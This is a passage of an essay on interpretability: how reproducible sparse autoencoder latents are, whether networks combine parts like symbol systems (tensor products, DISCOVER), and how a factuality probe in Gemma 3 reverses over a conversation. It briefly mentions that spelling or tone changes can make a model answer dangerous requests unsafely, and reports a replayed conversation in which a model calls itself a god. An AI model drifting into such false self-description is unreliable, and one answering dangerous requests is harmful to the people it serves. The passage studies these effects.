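A simple way to test whether a vocabulary belongs to the network is to train two SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping the data in the same order. Because latents are numbered arbitrarily, they used an algorithm that pairs the two SAEs' latents to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both paired with the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

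Sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 latents, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their latents from one run to the next. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, they shared only 30 percent. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so two latents this close do resemble each other. But this is a lenient standard for calling them tokens of the same perfectly definite type. Some of the latents without a counterpart were also meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single run therefore misses some understandable units that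 another run would find.

*Position* (2025), which argues that consistency should be a standard test of SAEs, reports a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable training. This need not contradict Paulo and Belrose's result, because 0.80 is an average similarity over pairs of latents, while they counted the pairs above a threshold. If 42 pairs out of 100 had a similarity of 0.95 and the other 58 had 0.69, the average would be about 0.80, but only 42 pairs would count as shared.

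The rest of the disagreement comes largely from the choice of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work in which more than 90 percent of latents were shared, but that work used smaller dictionaries and the ℓ1 penalty. They found that overlap fell with more latents and with a higher k, and rose with longer training. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. About 64 percent of latents recurred in all three runs when k was 64, 56 percent when it was 128, and 3 percent when it was 256. Many latents were rarely active when k was 256, but only about 16 percent of the others recurred.

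The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million activation vectors. After 5 million vectors, only 2 percent of latents closely matched the larger run, and after 50 million, 29 percent did. Reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run in both cases. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while many of its latents would still change with more data.

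Lim and colleagues also found that they could predict from a single run which latents would recur. Latents with close neighbours in the dictionary recurred more often. The researchers had expected isolated latents to recur most, since every run would have to find them, much as a digital alphabet works best when its types are far apart. Mistaking similar latents for the same one doesn't seem to explain the result. Matched latents were active on mostly the same text, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates were not.

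### Different directions in the same region

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied instability in more detail in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 percent. With k at 64, 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable. This is a better result than Paulo and Belrose's, but it comes from a small model and a smaller dictionary, and the matching used only decoder directions.

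Stable latents also mattered more to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Switching them off did much more damage than switching off unstable latents, even though the team switched off four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

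A further experiment indicates that the stable latents reflect something the network has learned. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Many latents still received descriptions that scored well, so no one could have told from the descriptions alone that the network had learned nothing.

The number of stable latents, however, depends on the method:

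| SAE design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

All five rows describe dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same layer of the same network. The last two reconstruct the activations equally well, yet one has about 1,700 more stable latents than the other. A researcher who took stable latents to be the network's token types would count a different number of types with each design. More training doesn't remove all the unstable latents. With TopK, their share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion activation vectors.

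Gerasimov and colleagues then found that the unstable latents of different runs don't match individually but together span similar subspaces. The directions of these latents in one run can be rebuilt fairly accurately from the main directions of those in another. However, the subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the full space, or more than 450 dimensions out of 768, so they narrow down the choice of units only a little.

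To see how such a pattern could arise, the team generated artificial activations from 100 known features, 80 in general positions and 20 crowded into a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Each latent for the crowded plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, but together these latents still captured the plane.

The 20 crowded features were as definite as the others, but the SAEs didn't find the same latents for them. A latent's failure to recur is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a definite type in that region. The network might equally well use the region for a continuous quantity, which has no privileged axes. The weekday circle in Llama has seven types in one plane, but finding them took interventions. Rerunning an SAE can't distinguish such a set of types from a continuous quantity.

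### Why the most important latents recur least

Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the most important latents were less reproducible than latents overall. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set a latent to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, the top 50 latents had a counterpart in another run in only 5 to 11 percent of comparisons, compared with 47 to 63 percent for whole dictionaries. If stable latents carry most of the signal, one would expect the most important latents to be the most reproducible.

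They traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain positions in the text. These activations put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied along a single direction. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

One latent along (1, 0) can rebuild the vector (10, 0) with a strength of 10. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can do it just as well if each has a strength of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Many other sets would also work, and training a TopK SAE with latents to spare does not favor any one of them, so each run ends up with its own. If a researcher switches off one latent of the pair, the rebuilt vector becomes (5, 6.67) or (5, −6.67), which is no longer on the original line.

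Delisle and Tan call latents of this kind tiles. They make up about 1 percent of a dictionary but dominate the top of the ranking in the most affected models. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lies outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage, as expected if most of the damage comes from disturbing the cancellation. A latent may therefore have a large effect on behaviour only because it cancels the other latents' errors, so a large effect does not establish that the latent is one of the network's own units.

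Massive activations also make dictionaries look more complete than they are. The SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96 percent of the variance, but nearly all of that variance was along the dominant direction. They left a third of the variance in other directions unexplained.

The conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they compared random samples of stable and unstable latents, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the extreme top of a ranking. Over whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility (0.11 to 0.19). The two Gemma models, in which the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, showed no reversal, with 87 and 92 percent of their top latents shared. Zhang and Wang report a related problem. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents that accounted for the largest share of total activation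 tended to be less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

Delisle and Tan dealt with the tiles by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the sharing rate of the top 50 from between 4 and 39.5 percent to between 73 and 99.5 percent. The rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so massive activations explain the reversal but not seed dependence in general.

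Adding an ℓ1 penalty to the TopK loss also worked for GPT-2, raising the rate from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. In the example, the penalty favours the single latent because its strength is 10, while the pair's strengths total 16.7. Yet latents partly aligned with the dominant direction still made up 73 percent of the top 50, and their number in the dictionary grew from 65 to 1,307. The runs now mostly agreed on these latents. The network was the same as before, so this agreement came from the change in the loss.

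### Latents that are active much of the time

SAEs also learn dense latents, which are active on 10 to 50 percent of text tokens even though the dictionary is meant to be sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents are just a by-product of training. They removed the subspace that the dense latents span from the activations of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The dense latents therefore depend on something in the network's activations, not just on the training process.

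Some of them track how far a text token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Others promote words with a particular first letter, or help regulate how certain the model is about the next word. A few seem to follow the current topic, so their meaning changes from text to text. It makes sense for information like position to be present all the time, because the model always needs it.

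Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, like (−0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6) in the toy dictionary. Strengths can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to cover both directions along one line. A single quantity in the network that can go up or down, such as distance from the start of a text, therefore appears in the dictionary as two types. Dense latents can thus be meaningful and still be poor candidates for Haugeland symbols.

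### Training for agreement

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, count an SAE as nearly identifiable if separate runs, given unlimited data, are sure to produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths for every activation vector. The order and signs of the latents may differ.

Two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still encode the same activation differently. For example, a dictionary that contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) can write the vector (2, 1) as 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, or as 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both versions use two latents and are equally accurate. Nelson and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Pythia-160M. Matched directions from two TopK runs had an average cosine of 0.81, but only 40 percent of the latents active in either run were active in both.

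They tried allowing negative strengths, which removes the need for opposite pairs. They also added a penalty that pushes latents used together towards being perpendicular, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. On artificial data made from 4,096 independently drawn directions, the overlap between active latents rose from 11 percent with an ordinary TopK SAE to 99.7 percent with all three changes.

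On Pythia, allowing negative strengths alone raised the overlap from 40 to 63 percent. Adding the penalty lowered it to 53 percent, and adding the better encoder lowered it further to 38 percent, although this last version reconstructed the activations most accurately. *Aligned Training* (2026), which fixes the relation between each latent's encoder and decoder directions, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse combination for every vector, also report more consistent dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and kept those that recurred most, which gave a more stable dictionary without losing accuracy.

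Nelson and colleagues blame the disappointing result on Pythia mainly on difficulties in optimisation. But the artificial data also differ from real activations in a more basic way, because they were made from a fixed list of directions. The proof that the codes are nearly identifiable also assumes that any latent can be the only one that two inputs share. Hierarchies break this assumption, because two inputs that share "short" always share "starts with S" as well. Quantities that vary smoothly, like the number of characters in a line, may have no fixed list of directions to recover.

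Better methods may well make dictionaries agree, and the experiment with random weights gives some reason to think that agreement on stable latents reflects the network. But agreement wouldn't show that the latents are the network's token types. Absorption lowers the loss, so every run could learn a latent for "starts with S" that doesn't fire on "short". Whether a latent picks out a type depends on how later layers respond to the activations it covers and to those it leaves out, and researchers have to test that by intervention, one latent or group of latents at a time. So far, SAEs have given them many good candidates to test, but no definite list of a network's types.

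## Whether networks combine parts as symbol systems do

Haugeland's conditions require a symbol system to have a settled vocabulary and also to combine its units by rule, so that the meaning of a compound depends on its parts and their arrangement. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so a network that recorded only which words were present couldn't tell the sentences apart.

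The classic argument that neural networks don't combine parts as symbol systems do comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who posed the disjunction problem, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist. They were writing about the mind, and wanted to refute connectionism, the theory that thinking is the spread of activation through a network.

### Why thought seemed to need parts

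Fodor and Pylyshyn start by observing that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might understand only one of them, because each entry can be learned separately, but speakers of a language don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and think that thought has it too, even in animals. Inference is also systematic. It would be strange if a mind could infer "John went to the store" from a sentence saying that John and one other person went, or John and three others, but not from one saying that John and two others went.

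Their next premise is that, to explain systematicity, the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John must consist of the same parts, put together in the same way. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if its complex representations have simpler ones as parts and get their meanings from those parts and their arrangement, and if its processes respond to this structure. In such a system, an operation that leads from "P and Q" to "P" works whatever P and Q are. The rule for cancelling addends in algebra is an operation of this kind.

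The last premise is that connectionist networks have no such parts. A network might have one node for "A and B" and another for "A". Activating the first node activates the second, so the network draws the right inference, but neither node is part of the other. The label "A and B" contains an "A", but the network would run the same way without labels. Each inference also needs its own connection, so a network might infer "A" from "A and B" but not "C" from "C and D". Spreading each node over many units doesn't solve this, because the resulting pattern can still lack meaningful parts, as the ASCII code for a letter does.

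Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed one exception, that a network could implement a classical system, much as a computer's circuits do. The parts would then exist at a higher level of description. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to such networks, but thought we would learn from them only what a classical mind is made of.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also grant that a connectionist could build a network without gaps in its abilities. But they object that one could just as easily build a network with gaps, so the theory doesn't explain why minds never have any. Language models are much more systematic than the networks of 1988. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that using these models doesn't bring to mind the patchy abilities that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. They cite a finding that about 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 generated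 had a syntactic structure found in none of its training sentences. If language models are systematic, then either they have constituents or systematicity doesn't require them, and we can't tell which from their outputs alone.

### Cats, dogs and a matrix

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky held that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. He rejected the choice between networks without symbolic structure and networks that merely implement a symbol system. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, call his view limitivism in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). Smolensky also devised the tensor product representation, a way for vectors to hold structures.

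It describes a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" has the role of object. The verb is the same in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so we can leave it out. If "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), adding them gives (1, 1) for both sentences.

Now let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler and a role is a matrix whose entries are the numbers of the filler multiplied by the numbers of the role. It has a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. With semicolons between rows, the two sentences come out as follows:

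cats as subject + dogs as object = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

dogs as subject + cats as object = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The matrices differ, and one can recover the fillers from them. Multiplying the first matrix by the subject role (1, 0) gives (1, 0), the vector for cats, and multiplying the second by the same role gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

This also works if the roles overlap, but reading a word exactly may require multiplying by a vector other than its role. Suppose the object role is (0.6, 0.8). "Cats chase dogs" becomes [1 0; 0.6 0.8], and multiplying this matrix by the subject role gives (1, 0.6), which is cats with a trace of dogs. Multiplying the matrix instead by (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the object role, removes the trace and gives exactly (1, 0). Every role has a vector like this as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others.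 If there are more roles than dimensions, some roles must be weighted sums of others, and the reading may be only approximate.

Activation vectors are lists rather than matrices, so McCoy and colleagues add a step that converts one into the other:

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f₁ and r₁ are the vectors of a filler and its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it. Afterwards, no single number has to correspond to a word or a position, but a later layer can easily undo the change.

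It is debatable whether such a vector has parts in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. The written formula "A and B" contains an "A", whereas no region of the vector is "cats". But in a note on how brains might encode formulas, Fodor and Pylyshyn ask only that the same physical relation stand for "and", whatever it joins. The tensor product is uniform in this way because it binds any filler to any role by the same operation. They also insist that the structure of the representations must cause the system's behavior. Researchers can test that in a network by changing one part and leaving the rest alone.

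However, the construction does not provide definite types. The mathematics allows the subject to be a blend of 0.7 cats and 0.3 dogs, and Smolensky and others have developed systems that use such blends deliberately.

### An equation in place of a network's vectors

Smolensky introduced tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues ask whether ordinary networks learn them in training. Their method, DISCOVER, fits an equation of the form above to a network's vectors, then replaces the vectors with the equation's output.

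Their first example is a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and the other half writes the output from that vector. The researchers first chose fillers and roles, such as the letters and their positions counted from the left. They then adjusted the filler and role vectors, W and b until the equation's output was as close as possible to the network's vectors. Finally, they gave the equation's output to the second half of the network and counted how often it wrote the whole reversed list correctly.

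The substitution worked at least 99.98 percent of the time in all ten copies of the network when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. Counting only from the left gave poor results, although it is a sensible way to encode a list. The equation therefore cannot fit just any set of vectors. With positions counted from the left, for example, it requires the vector for Q M Z minus the one for Q S plus the one for V S to equal the vector for V M Z.

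A scheme with more roles can still do worse. McCoy and colleagues tested four network designs, including two kinds of transformer, on copying lists, reversing them and interleaving letters from the two ends. A scheme that identified each letter's position by its two neighbours required 729 roles, yet it did worse than the two-ended scheme, which has 21, for every design and task. The two-ended scheme had an average accuracy of 97.3 percent in the worst of the twelve combinations of design and task, and over 99 percent in the rest.

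The structure seems to depend on what the task requires. For networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, an equation without positions also worked fairly well.

### What a full stop contains

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models with public weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so there is no obvious choice of vector to represent a sentence. They chose the one at the full stop, the earliest position where the model has access to the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding words from this vector, then gave it the equation's version of the vector instead.

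For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, whether it used the model's own vectors or the equation's. For lists of three to five nouns, it did about equally well with both. For sentences with more varied syntax, it did better with the equation's vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it recovered 96 percent of these sentences exactly from the equation's vectors and 71 percent from the model's own.

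McCoy and colleagues conclude that the full stop has the structure in the equation but realises it imperfectly. The decoder learned to rely on this structure, and the equation supplies a cleaner version. This is the most plausible explanation, since the decoder never saw the equation's vectors during training. But it means the model's own vectors fall short of Haugeland's standard for tokens, at least for this decoder, because about a quarter of the time, variation that the equation leaves out determined whether the decoder read the sentence correctly.

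The structure at the full stop is also mostly word order. An equation that used grammatical roles such as "subject" did worse than one that used positions counted from both ends, even when the researchers trained the decoder to write out a grammatical analysis. Because the researchers trained the decoder themselves, the experiment couldn't show that the language models use any of this structure.

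### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

To find out whether a model uses it, the team had GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, do six tasks of a kind that people have traditionally explained with symbols. In three of them, it worked out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, chose the conclusion that follows from two premises, and predicted the output of short Python programs. The other three were turning English sentences into the passive, changing their tense, and making them into questions.

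This time there was no separate decoder. The researchers left the fixed instructions alone but replaced the vectors for the rest of the input with the equation's, at every token and in all 25 layers (counting the initial embeddings as one). GPT-OSS then had to use these vectors to write its answer. With its own vectors, it was right 76 percent of the time in logic, 94 percent for passives and over 96 percent for the other tasks. With the best equation, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of these figures on every task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

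In the best equation, each position represents the current token together with all earlier ones. An earlier token's role combines its own place with the current token's place, so "spy" in "The spy helped the poet" has one role at "helped" and another at "poet". Equations that assumed each position represents only its own token did worse. The best scheme used many roles, from 185 in arithmetic to 3,771 in code, and this number might explain its success. McCoy and colleagues think it doesn't, partly because the scheme beat the two-ended scheme in logic despite having fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

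### Moving "clever"

The researchers also edited single parts to test whether the network responds to them separately, which replacing every vector at once doesn't show. For example, in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtracted the equation's vector for "clever" as an adjective of the subject and added its vector for "clever" as an adjective of the object. If the edit works, the network behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

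Across the six tasks, 90.3 percent of edits to GPT-OSS had the intended effect, in 100 trials of each of 31 kinds of edit. When the model was changing tenses, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98 percent of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8 percent of the time, even though a verb in the clause then had to change from singular to plural. In arithmetic, one kind of edit replaced a number and worked 97.8 percent of the time. For example, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

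The Python programs tested variable binding, the connection of a name with its value. Each prompt defined two functions, "change" and "alter", and two lists, x and y, in varying order, then applied one function to one list. An edit that switched the list named in the call gave the right new output 96 percent of the time, and one that switched the function did so 95 percent of the time. For these edits to work, the model must use the name to find the right definition.

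The edits also show where the structure is. Editing only the vector at a word was nearly enough to replace that word. To change a word's role, the researchers also had to edit the vectors at later positions; otherwise accuracy dropped substantially. "Clever as an adjective of the object" is therefore not a unit that one could read at a single position, like a word on a page.

A further experiment tested whether the roles are grammatical or only reflect word order. Moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth in both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but "tutor" and "librarian" have different grammatical roles in the two sentences. If the model represented only word order, an edit made for one sentence should work on the other. It almost never did with prepositional phrases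 like these. With relative clauses, an edit made for the other sentence sometimes worked, in the worst case 61 percent of the time, which shouldn't happen if roles are perfectly definite types.

### Pairings the equation had not met

A network might also store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated vectors that share no "cats" component. Fodor and Pylyshyn reject such a scheme for minds. If "John as lover" is a primitive feature, it is no more related to "John as beloved" than to "has a handle", so the scheme doesn't explain why anyone who can think that John loves someone can also think that someone loves John. The dictionary entries for "blue square" and "blue circle" raised the same problem for sparse autoencoders.

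Good substitution results can't rule out that a network represents each pairing of a letter and a position, such as C in third place, separately. McCoy and colleagues built a network that gave every pairing its own random vector, and DISCOVER still fitted it well, because an equation with enough dimensions can learn each pairing separately. They therefore withheld some pairings while fitting the equation, then tested the equation on lists that contained them.

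If the network doesn't reuse its parts, the equation can place letters from unseen pairings no better than chance. Three letters can fill three empty places in six ways, so the chance of placing them all correctly is one in six, or 1/n! for n letters. Once the lists contained unseen pairings, the equation failed completely on the network with random vectors but still worked on a network that the researchers had built with tensor products.

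They also had to encourage the equation to reuse parts, which they did by penalising it for using many dimensions. In GPT-OSS, the equation had the following accuracy on examples with two unseen pairings, where guessing would be right half the time. The figures come from the examples the researchers used to set the penalty's strength.

| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
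| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Logic | 79% | 94% |
| Code | 93% | 100% |
| Passives | 100% | 100% |
| Tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

On separate test examples with more unseen pairings, the equation again did much better than guessing on every task except arithmetic. At full stops in three language models, the penalty raised accuracy on examples with five unseen pairings from zero to between 86 and 90 percent. Guessing would be right once in 120 times. Evidently, many equations can fit the same vectors, and only some reuse parts. But no penalty could make an equation predict unseen pairings if the network represented them arbitrarily. The arithmetic result may mean that GPT-OSS doesn't treat a number in first place and the same number in third place as two uses of one part, but it could also be noise.

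Only the equation was missing these pairings. The words had appeared in many positions in the language models' training data, so the test concerns how the models' vectors are organised, not whether the models can handle new combinations. Other work has found that networks often fail to handle them. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn sentences into representations of their meaning. If a word like "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object.

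McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations they have encountered. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong that networks without a built-in symbol system have no constituents, but right that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity.

### Symbols in the problem or in the mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, had taken a more cautious view of symbols in 2025. They rely on David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what problem a system has to solve and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns which representations and processes the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns how these are physically realised. For example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, but we need to study their feathers and muscles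 to explain how they do it. Likewise, logic might describe the problem a reasoner faces even if nothing inside the reasoner applies logical rules.

They think this may be the best place for symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that people have symbolic mechanisms from abilities such as systematicity. Neural networks now have similar abilities, so those abilities are no longer good evidence for such mechanisms in people. Networks acquire them by training on language, code and mathematics. These are products of symbolic systems, so the networks learn to approximate such systems.

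The errors that networks make fit this view. Griffiths and colleagues mention that capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Knowledge of the world also interferes when people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. A process that followed formal rules of logic would not be affected by that knowledge.

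They say that anyone defending symbols at the algorithmic level needs new evidence, or a better understanding of how networks might implement them, but they don't claim that networks have no symbols inside. DISCOVER provides new evidence for symbols at that level, and McCoy and colleagues conclude from it that symbols matter to how networks process information as well as to how people train them.

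The experiments support a symbolic description of the representations at the algorithmic level, although the choice of tasks partly guaranteed the result. Every task McCoy and colleagues used has an exact symbolic solution, and a network can't turn a sentence into the passive without keeping track of which noun is the subject. But the task doesn't determine how the network keeps track. The network could have used unrelated vectors for each pairing, and then the equation could not have predicted the vectors for unseen pairings.

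An algorithm also needs processes, which DISCOVER doesn't examine. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. They leave to future work how networks build such vectors and what later layers do with them.

Circuit studies address this question by tracing which components of a network carry out a task. Griffiths and colleagues describe induction heads, attention components that copy earlier text largely regardless of its content, which is close to following a rule that responds only to form. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2's induction heads work with other components that detect the repeated name and suppress it, and the model correctly continues with "Mary". But the circuit breaks down after small changes in syntax that a person would hardly notice, even though a rule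 of grammar would still apply.

Researchers have also found function vectors, which work somewhat like operators. A researcher extracts a vector from a few examples of, say, words and their antonyms, and adds it to the model's activations in a new context. The model then produces antonyms without being instructed to. Yang and colleagues report symbolic mechanisms for abstract reasoning in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In a study of variable binding, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2026), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger find that language models use a mixture of mechanisms to retrieve an item bound to another earlier in the text. Some components therefore behave like general rules, but the way a network combines them may be specific to certain forms of sentence. Griffiths and colleagues' description of the process still seems the better one.

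### Which conditions an approximation meets

An equation can reproduce a network's behaviour and still have properties that the network lacks. McCoy and colleagues point out that an equation that counts positions from both ends would perfectly fit a network that counts only from the left, because the extra information doesn't worsen the fit. They set out to show that some tensor product fits, not to identify the one a network uses. A good fit therefore doesn't settle whether the network itself meets Haugeland's conditions.

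Combination has the best support, because of the unseen pairings. But Haugeland asks for a limited number of rules that cover an unlimited number of compounds, and the equations cover only a limited number of compounds. The two-ended scheme has 21 roles because lists of one to six letters have 21 places in total. A seven-letter list would need seven more roles, and the equation has no vectors for them. Tensor products can in principle represent nested structures, which would remove this limit, but the experiments didn't use them that way.

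The substitutions also give some evidence that only type and position matter. The equation computes each vector from words and roles alone, so it discards any other difference between two uses of the same word in the same role. GPT-OSS answered about as well without those differences. The researchers tested only narrow tasks and scored only whether the answers were correct, so the differences may still matter for other tasks or for other qualities of a reply, such as its tone.

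The case for definite types is weaker. The equation's fillers are definite because the researchers took them from text tokens and chose tasks in which a word is either present or absent. It is doubtful that the model's own roles are equally definite, since edits meant for one role sometimes worked on another. There is also no single interpretation for the whole network. The team fitted a separate equation for each task and each layer, 150 in all for GPT-OSS, and didn't test whether "subject" has the same vector across tasks.

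McCoy and colleagues accept that the networks are only approximately symbolic. As evidence, they cite the edits' average success rate of 90.3 percent, but an edit can also fail because the equation is slightly off, so this figure doesn't measure how reliably the model reads its own vectors. Haugeland also allows tokens to be physically imperfect, as long as the system recovers their type almost every time, as a disk drive does.

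The vectors at full stops fail that test, at least with the decoder the researchers trained. GPT-OSS may do better with its own vectors in the six tasks. In logic, it was wrong about a quarter of the time, and the equation's cleaner vectors made little difference, so most of these mistakes probably come from how the model uses the premises rather than from misreading them.

An approximation may be good enough for a single step, but it usually isn't for a long chain of steps, as Haugeland's example of betting with sand shows. If each step is 99 percent reliable and one mistake spoils the result, a chain of a hundred steps will succeed only 37 percent of the time. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar point about inference. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout.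 If it stands for relations that are merely similar, the premises don't guarantee the conclusion.

Language models can partly remedy this problem by writing down intermediate results. Because text tokens are exact, small errors in the activations don't build up from one written step to the next, although the model may still write the wrong token. A model that combines parts only approximately in its activations can therefore carry out a long symbolic calculation by writing out the steps, as the larger models did in the task with four boxes.

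## Whether a unit keeps one meaning

Haugeland's last condition requires a unit to keep its meaning across contexts and across the parts of the network that use it. McCoy and colleagues' results leave open whether "subject" has the same vector in every task. Researchers can test part of this condition by taking a direction whose meaning seems clear in short prompts and checking whether it still has that meaning later in a conversation.

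### A factuality direction over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues did this with a direction for factuality. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Each question appeared twice, once with "Yes" as its answer and once with "No", and they recorded the activation vector at the answer. They then trained a probe to separate the factual answers from the non-factual ones.

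To measure how well the probe does this for a set of questions, they compute a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's reading, q is a question, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the non-factual one. If the probe gives 3 for the factual answer and −2 for the other, the question adds 5 to the margin. If it gives −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe rates wrong answers as more factual than right ones overall.

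The margin shrank when the model was told that today is "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After two examples of reversed answers, the margin was negative. A direction for ethics also flipped. The probe may therefore have found a direction for the expected answer, which is normally the factual one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to separate factual from non-factual answers in both cases.

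They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, the new probe still separated right from wrong answers to general questions. But on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the margin was negative. The result was similar when the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. The reversal appeared in nearly every layer where factuality was readable, from about a third of the way through the network onward.

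The model's accuracy on the same questions also changed:

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

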